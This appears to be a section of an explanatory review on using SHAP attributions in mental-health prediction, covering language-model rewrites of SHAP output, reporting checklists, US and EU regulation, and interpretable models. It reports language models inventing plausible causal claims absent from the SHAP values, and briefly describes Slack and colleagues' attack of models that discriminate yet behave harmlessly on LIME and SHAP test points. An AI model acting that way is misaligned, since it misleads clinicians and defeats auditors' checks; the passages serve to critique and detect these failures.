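Since clinicians find the plots hard to read, some researchers use a language model to turn the SHAP values into a paragraph. Kandala and colleagues propose a system that combines SHAP output with clinical guidelines and the patient's history. They describe an existing pipeline in which an XGBoost model predicts suicide risk from clinical notes, and a language model rewrites the SHAP output to fit SAFE-T, a standard way of assessing that risk.

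Text can provide information that a plot lacks, such as an explanation of the unit, the fact that a value is within the normal range or a recent change in the patient's medication. It can also combine three overlapping sleep features into one sentence. The blood-product experiment suggests that clinicians respond to this kind of help, since a clinical explanation raised their satisfaction and the weight they gave to the advice.

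Rago and colleagues found that the format of an explanation can matter more than the method used to generate it. They showed members of the public and medical students either SHAP values or a simpler explanation, which gives the change in predicted risk if one feature returns to a healthy baseline. Participants said they understood and trusted the simpler explanation more, but when the researchers accounted for format, only its text version was rated higher than the SHAP chart.

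In some ways, the preferred text was no easier to interpret. In one example, a patient had a 31.9% predicted risk of cancer. According to the text, difficulty swallowing increased the risk by about 31%, age by 29% and indigestion by 22%. The six listed changes add up to 108 percentage points because, when several features act together, removing any one of them can remove much of the same risk. This method counts that shared risk repeatedly, whereas SHAP divides it among the features.

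Even a single sentence about a SHAP value can mislead. *AI Applications Integrating Legal and Regulatory Perspectives in Mental Health* gives an example of a message telling patients that their sleeping patterns "accounted for 60%" of a prediction of depression risk. For Anna, SHAP gave short sleep +7 percentage points, low life satisfaction +8, pain +5 and income −3. Her sleep could "account for" 41% of the difference between her predicted risk and the average, 30% of the total size of the contributions (ignoring their signs) or 17% of her predicted risk. A patient might take any of these figures to mean the share of their depression caused by bad sleep.

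A language model can also add causes that are not in the SHAP values. Given Anna's four contributions, it might write, "Anna's depression is driven partly by poor sleep, which her pain is probably making worse. Treating her insomnia should lower her risk."

| Claim in the text | What the model and SHAP provide |
|---|---|
| Anna has depression | A 41% predicted risk of reaching a questionnaire cut-off in two years |
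| Poor sleep is driving it | Short sleep raised the predicted risk by 7 points |
| Pain is making her sleep worse | Separate contributions for pain and sleep, with no link between them |
| Treating insomnia should lower her risk | Nothing about treatment |

Each addition is medically plausible, so a clinician may not notice it. Language models are trained on medical writing that often connects pain, sleep and depression in this way, and they are more likely to add these connections when asked for a coherent clinical story. Checking the numbers in the text against the SHAP values would not catch these errors, because none of the numbers is wrong.

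Retrieving guidelines can make the problem less obvious. A guideline may correctly recommend therapy for insomnia, but if the recommendation is cited next to Anna's SHAP value, it can look like a finding from the model about her. Kandala and colleagues acknowledge that generated explanations may be false or unfaithful to the model. They did not test their proposed system with clinicians.

The labels in the language model's input can imply that a factor causes or prevents the outcome. Kandala and colleagues describe the SHAP output in the suicide-risk pipeline as "key risk and protective factors". Carla, the invented patient who sleeps ten hours when she is depressed, got a negative SHAP value for long sleep from a model that used only hours slept. That labelling would make her long sleep a protective factor, and the text might encourage her clinician to preserve it even though it is a sign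 of her relapse.

*Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* asked 12 cardiologists to rate reports that a language model had written from SHAP values for heartbeat recordings. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust in the prediction, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The survey measured their opinions of the reports, not whether they could tell right predictions from wrong ones. To test whether Anna's doctor could, researchers would have to include wrong predictions and texts with invented causes, and compare the doctor's decisions with those made from the prediction alone.

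## What should be checked and reported before attributions are used in care?

The best-supported use of SHAP is to help researchers find faults in a model before it is used with patients. If a hospital's code number ranks among the top predictors of depression, the model relies on something that may not carry over to other hospitals. Researchers can spot this problem without knowing whether the hospital causes depression.

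### Finding faults in a model

Some kinds of feature deserve suspicion whenever they rank high:

- A site code. Suppose researchers pool equal numbers of people from a specialist clinic, where 40% are depressed, and a general practice, where 10% are. A model that knows only where each person came from reaches an AUC of 0.70, although it can't tell apart any two patients at the same site. Its SHAP value for the site is about +0.9 or −0.9 log-odds, enough to top many bar plots.
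- A missing-data flag. Some patients are too ill to finish a questionnaire, so a model can learn that a gap means depression. XGBoost can do this without a separate flag, because it learns which branch to use for missing values. If a new clinic's gaps come from a faulty tablet, the model will raise the predicted risk of everyone affected.
- A later event, such as a referral that staff recorded after the diagnosis.

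A high SHAP rank is a reason to check how the feature entered the data. Researchers can then remove the feature, retrain the model and test the retrained model at a site that contributed no training data.

Lundberg and colleagues plotted the errors of their model of how long hospital procedures take and found real faults, in addition to the operating-room swap they had planted. The feature for general anaesthesia suddenly added to the error for a short time, and the researchers traced this to a temporary configuration problem in the electronic records. Another feature began to add to the error because one heart procedure had become quicker after changes in technology and staff.

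Researchers found two better-known faults in medical models without using SHAP. One was in the model that treated asthma as a sign of low risk. The other, which Padmanabhan and colleagues also cite, was in a neural network that Zech and colleagues trained in 2018 to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The network relied partly on marks specific to each hospital. Pneumonia was far more common in one hospital's images than in the other's, so recognising the hospital was enough to make many predictions look good.

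SHAP can also miss a fault. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated against real people but behaved harmlessly on the artificial cases that LIME and Kernel SHAP use. Faults can also be missed when nobody intends to hide them. If a model uses latitude, travel time and phone use together as a proxy for school, each feature may have only a modest SHAP value. A bar plot with no suspicious features at the top is therefore weak evidence that the model is sound.

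### A checklist for the attributions

In the same paper, published in July 2026, Rebecca Sarpong and Daniel Commey propose ten items that any study using feature attributions should report. They offer the list as a proposal, not as a standard that the field has agreed on. It covers many kinds of model, so some items need translating for tree ensembles:

| Item | What a mental-health paper should state |
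|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | The algorithm, the training data, the label, and whether SHAP values are in log-odds or probabilities |
| 2. Features and display | How the researchers built and grouped the features, and whether a plot shows signed or absolute values |
| 3. Reference | Who is in the background data, how many people there are, and how the researchers chose them |
| 4. Value function | Path-dependent, interventional or conditional SHAP |
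| 5. Calculation strategy | Exact TreeSHAP or an approximation such as the Saabas method, with software versions and settings |
| 6. Mathematical properties | Which of the Shapley properties hold for the chosen version |
| 7. Approximation and uncertainty | Random seeds, and how much the ranking changes when the model is retrained |
| 8. Sanity check | Whether a model trained on shuffled labels gives a different ranking |
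| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Whether changing a top feature changes the output as expected, and whether similar patients get similar explanations |
| 10. Known problems | Which features are correlated, and how this could affect the ranking |

Items 1, 3 and 4 matter most, because the same number can mean different things depending on the answers to them. For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend interventional TreeSHAP by default. They suggest also discussing the conditional version when features have a meaningful built-in relationship, such as when one column is calculated from another.

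The paper includes a completed checklist for a boosted-tree model of credit risk, but mental-health researchers need to go further. Item 7 reads "exact computation; no sampling error", which is true of the arithmetic for one model and one set of 1,000 reference records. It doesn't cover how much the attributions would vary if the model were trained on different people, which Sarpong and Commey list among the open problems. In a study of 55 people, that variation may be the largest source of uncertainty.

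The example for item 8 compares the attributions with those from a model with random weights. This suits neural networks better than decision trees, which don't have such weights. For trees, researchers can instead shuffle the labels, retrain the model and recalculate the SHAP values. If a feature still ranks first, its rank may reflect how the training algorithm chooses splits. For example, a feature with many distinct values offers more possible splits.

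The example reports an "infidelity" of 0.012 for item 9. Infidelity measures how badly the attributions predict the effect on the output of adding small random noise to the features. It has no agreed threshold, and adding noise makes little sense for a feature such as marital status. A clinician would learn more from an ICE plot for a few patients.

### One results paragraph, rewritten

Suppose 120 outpatients wear a watch for eight weeks and fill in the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7 every two weeks. The researchers use each fortnight's data to detect a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, and write:

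> XGBoost detected depression with 91% accuracy. SHAP identified poor sleep as the strongest driver of depression (0.42), followed by anxiety (0.35) and inactivity (0.31). Each additional hour of sleep reduced the risk. Clinicians should therefore target sleep to prevent depression.

The paragraph gives no unit, SHAP version, reference group or margin of error. Before rewriting it, the researchers would have to add a statement such as this one to their methods:

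> We used exact TreeSHAP to compute interventional SHAP values for the final model's log-odds output. The background data were one randomly chosen record from each of 100 training participants. The supplement lists software versions, settings and seeds.

They would also have to run some new analyses. With invented results for these, the claims could become:

| Original claim | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|
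| XGBoost detected depression with 91% accuracy. | In tests on people the model had not seen, the AUC for a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more was 0.74 (95% interval 0.65 to 0.83). Among records with a predicted risk near 30%, 34% had such a score. |
| Poor sleep was the strongest driver of depression. | Sleep had the largest mean absolute SHAP value (0.42 log-odds). It ranked first in 58% of 200 models that we retrained on resampled participants. Sleep and activity had a correlation of 0.66, so another SHAP version could reverse their order. |
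| Anxiety came second. | The GAD-7 score ranked second. The GAD-7 and PHQ-9 both ask about restlessness, and the AUC fell to 0.69 without the GAD-7. |
| Each additional hour of sleep reduced the risk. | The model tended to give a lower output when people slept longer during the two weeks that the PHQ-9 covered. |
| Clinicians should target sleep to prevent depression. | A trial could test whether improving sleep prevents depression. |

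Two of the original claims do not follow from SHAP values and resemble misreadings that Sarpong and Commey found in published papers. One is that a feature with a larger attribution matters more for the underlying phenomenon. The other is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its attribution.

The rewritten version is longer and less exciting. It also allows a clinician to see that the ranking is shaky, which the original concealed.

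### What TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI add

The attribution checklist has no item on whether the model predicts well for new patients. Two general guidelines for clinical prediction models cover most of this topic.

Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, list 27 items that studies should report, whether they use regression or machine learning. The statement is a guide to reporting and not a tool for judging quality, so a poor study can comply by describing its weaknesses fully. The accompanying *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist* (2024) gives more detail:

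- Authors should report at least discrimination, for which AUC is the usual measure, and calibration, with a calibration plot. Performance figures need confidence intervals.
- If people contribute several records, authors should report the number of people and confirm that nobody's records fall on both sides of a split.
- Authors who balanced the classes should explain why, and describe how they recalibrated the predictions afterwards.
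- Authors should describe any tests of how much the selected features, performance and individual predictions change when the model is rebuilt.
- Other researchers should be able to obtain the model, or the paper should explain why they can't.

The last of these would also help with SHAP, because anyone with the model and suitable background data could recalculate the values using another version of SHAP.

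PROBAST+AI (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging studies of prediction models. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it. An assessor answers each on a scale from "yes" to "no", then judges the quality of the development and the risk of bias in the reported performance. The assessor judges these separately because researchers can test a poorly developed model well.

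One question is whether researchers who balanced the classes also tested the model on data that had not been balanced. Xia and colleagues probably did not, since their test set seems to contain equal numbers of depressed and non-depressed records. Other questions cover sample size, leakage, and whether the features would be available when a clinician wants to use the model.

Neither guideline has an item about explaining predictions. A study could satisfy both and still publish a SHAP plot without a unit. The three lists therefore work best together:

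| Check | TRIPOD+AI | PROBAST+AI | Sarpong and Commey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Yes | Yes | No |
| One person's records in training and test data | Yes | Yes, as leakage | No |
| Timing of features and outcome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Features that help define the outcome | In some cases | Partly | No |
| SHAP version, unit and background data | No | No | Yes |
| Correlated features | No | No | Yes |
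| Stability of the SHAP ranking after retraining | Only stability of the model | No | Only seeds and calculation error |

As the bottom row shows, none of the three has an item that clearly requires researchers to report how stable a ranking is. Researchers who publish a ranking from a small study should report its stability anyway.

### US guidance on decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law exempts certain decision-support software, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The guidance isn't legally binding. Software that falls outside the exemption remains a device under FDA oversight.

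Software must meet four criteria to be exempt. It must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns from sensors. It must work with ordinary medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision rather than direct it. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

A SHAP plot could help only with the last of these criteria. Many sensing models may fail an earlier one, because the FDA counts repeated measurements from a sensor as a pattern. The boundary isn't sharp, however. One of the agency's examples of exempt software uses a lung patient's age and average daily steps to suggest follow-up options. A depression model that used only average steps might resemble that example, but one that analysed a continuous heart-rate recording probably would not. An app that showed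 its recommendations to patients would also remain a device, because the exemption covers only software for professionals.

For the independent review, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the inputs, method, data and validation results. The software should also flag missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. The agency warns against overloading users with information and notes that developers may need to test whether users understand it.

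In one of the agency's examples, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram but fails the criterion partly because the doctor can't see which key variables influenced the advice. A SHAP plot might show those variables, but it would not provide the other missing information, such as which inputs the software takes from the record and whether the training and test data were independent.

The other example is software that ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. It fails because the doctor can't read the full studies or see which of them best match the patient, and because it leaves out warnings from the drug labels. SHAP values would solve none of these problems. The guidance does not name SHAP or any other feature-attribution method as a requirement or as sufficient evidence.

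### The EU AI Act

Padmanabhan and colleagues summarise the EU AI Act as requiring providers to disclose a system's use, purpose and limitations. The Act, as adopted in 2024, has stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk. These include many kinds of medical software that need an outside assessment before sale.

Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. Where applicable, the instructions must describe what information the system can provide to help explain its output. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can interpret the output correctly, can decide not to use it, and know about automation bias.

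Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies to a separate list of uses, such as emergency triage and access to public benefits, so it doesn't automatically cover every medical device. Even where the right applies, a list of SHAP values would be a poor explanation because it describes the model's output, not how a clinician used it.

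The Act doesn't name a feature-attribution method either. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, so developers need to check which dates apply to their product.

### Using a model that people can read directly

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models…* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on models people can read, not on complex models with separate explanations.

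She argues in part that a separate explanation can't match a complex model everywhere, because if it did, the explanation could replace the model. Ben's SHAP values, for example, don't show what the model would predict if he slept longer.

Rudin also disputes the belief that readable models must be less accurate. She argues that when data consist of meaningful features, many different models often predict about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. Researchers who can read a model can also spot errors in the data and design better features, which may improve its accuracy.

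Logistic regression is the most familiar readable model, but it normally treats each feature's effect as a straight line in log-odds. An explainable boosting machine allows curves:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(j,k)} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

Here p is the predicted risk, β₀ is a starting value, and each f_j is a curve for one feature. The last sum covers a limited number of feature pairs. The algorithm cycles through the features many times, growing small trees on one feature at a time, then adds up each feature's trees to form its curve. It then repeats this process for the chosen pairs.

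Suppose the curve for sleep is at +0.6 for five hours and −0.2 for seven, and sleep isn't in any pair. Changing a patient's entry from five to seven hours would then lower the output by 0.8 log-odds, whatever her other answers were. A waterfall plot can't show this. If the model has no pairs at all, a feature's interventional SHAP value is the height of its curve minus the curve's average height in the background data, so SHAP adds very little.

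### How much accuracy would researchers give up?

The main reply to Rudin is that tree ensembles can be more accurate, as Lundberg and colleagues found on three medical datasets. But in the mental-health studies described earlier, their advantage over logistic regression was usually small. XGBoost's best AUC was about 0.02 higher in the studies by Geurgas, Xia, Wu and their colleagues.

Wu and colleagues' results support Rudin's point about features. XGBoost's large lead mostly disappeared when the researchers added each day's difference from the patient's own average as a feature.

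The largest advantage for a flexible model, 14 percentage points of accuracy in the 2025 Depresjon study, is the least trustworthy, because flexible models benefit more if they can recognise participants. Similarly, a 2019 review by Christodoulou and colleagues, cited by Moons and colleagues, found that across clinical prediction, machine learning had an average advantage over logistic regression in comparisons at high risk of bias but not in those at low risk.

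These comparisons tested logistic regression, not explainable boosting machines, which can fit curved relationships and some interactions. They also don't show that a tree ensemble is never worth using. A sensible approach is to train a readable model and an ensemble on the same person-wise splits, and choose the readable one unless the ensemble is better by more than the uncertainty in the comparison.

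### Faults that remain visible but unsolved

The asthma case shows the value and the limits of readable models. In a 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues recount how researchers in the 1990s noticed that readable rules for predicting death from pneumonia wrongly linked asthma to a lower risk. A neural network trained on the same data was more accurate, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because they couldn't check what else it had learned. Caruana and colleagues later trained a forerunner of the explainable boosting machine on pneumonia data. It performed about as well as a random forest (AUC 0.86 against 0.85), and its asthma term again lowered the predicted risk.

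So the readable model learned the same misleading association, but doctors could see the term and change it. Changing it still doesn't show how high the risk would be for asthma patients without intensive treatment, because the data contain few such patients.

Readable models have the same weaknesses. A logistic regression for depression without a good measure of severity can also make antidepressants look harmful. Overlap between measures also remains a problem, as in the burnout model that ranked trait anxiety first. That model was a linear regression, so readers could have inspected its coefficients without SHAP.

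Small samples can make interpretable models unstable too. With 55 participants, the curve for age in an explainable boosting machine may rise at 43 only because two patients were that age. When sleep and activity are correlated, their regression coefficients can change considerably between samples. Researchers therefore need to retrain these models on resampled participants and report how much the curves and coefficients change.

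A readable model doesn't guarantee better decisions either. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who saw a simple model's workings could predict its output more easily, but they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, possibly because the extra detail distracted them. A clinic that replaces SHAP plots with a readable model would still need to test whether its staff can recognise wrong predictions.
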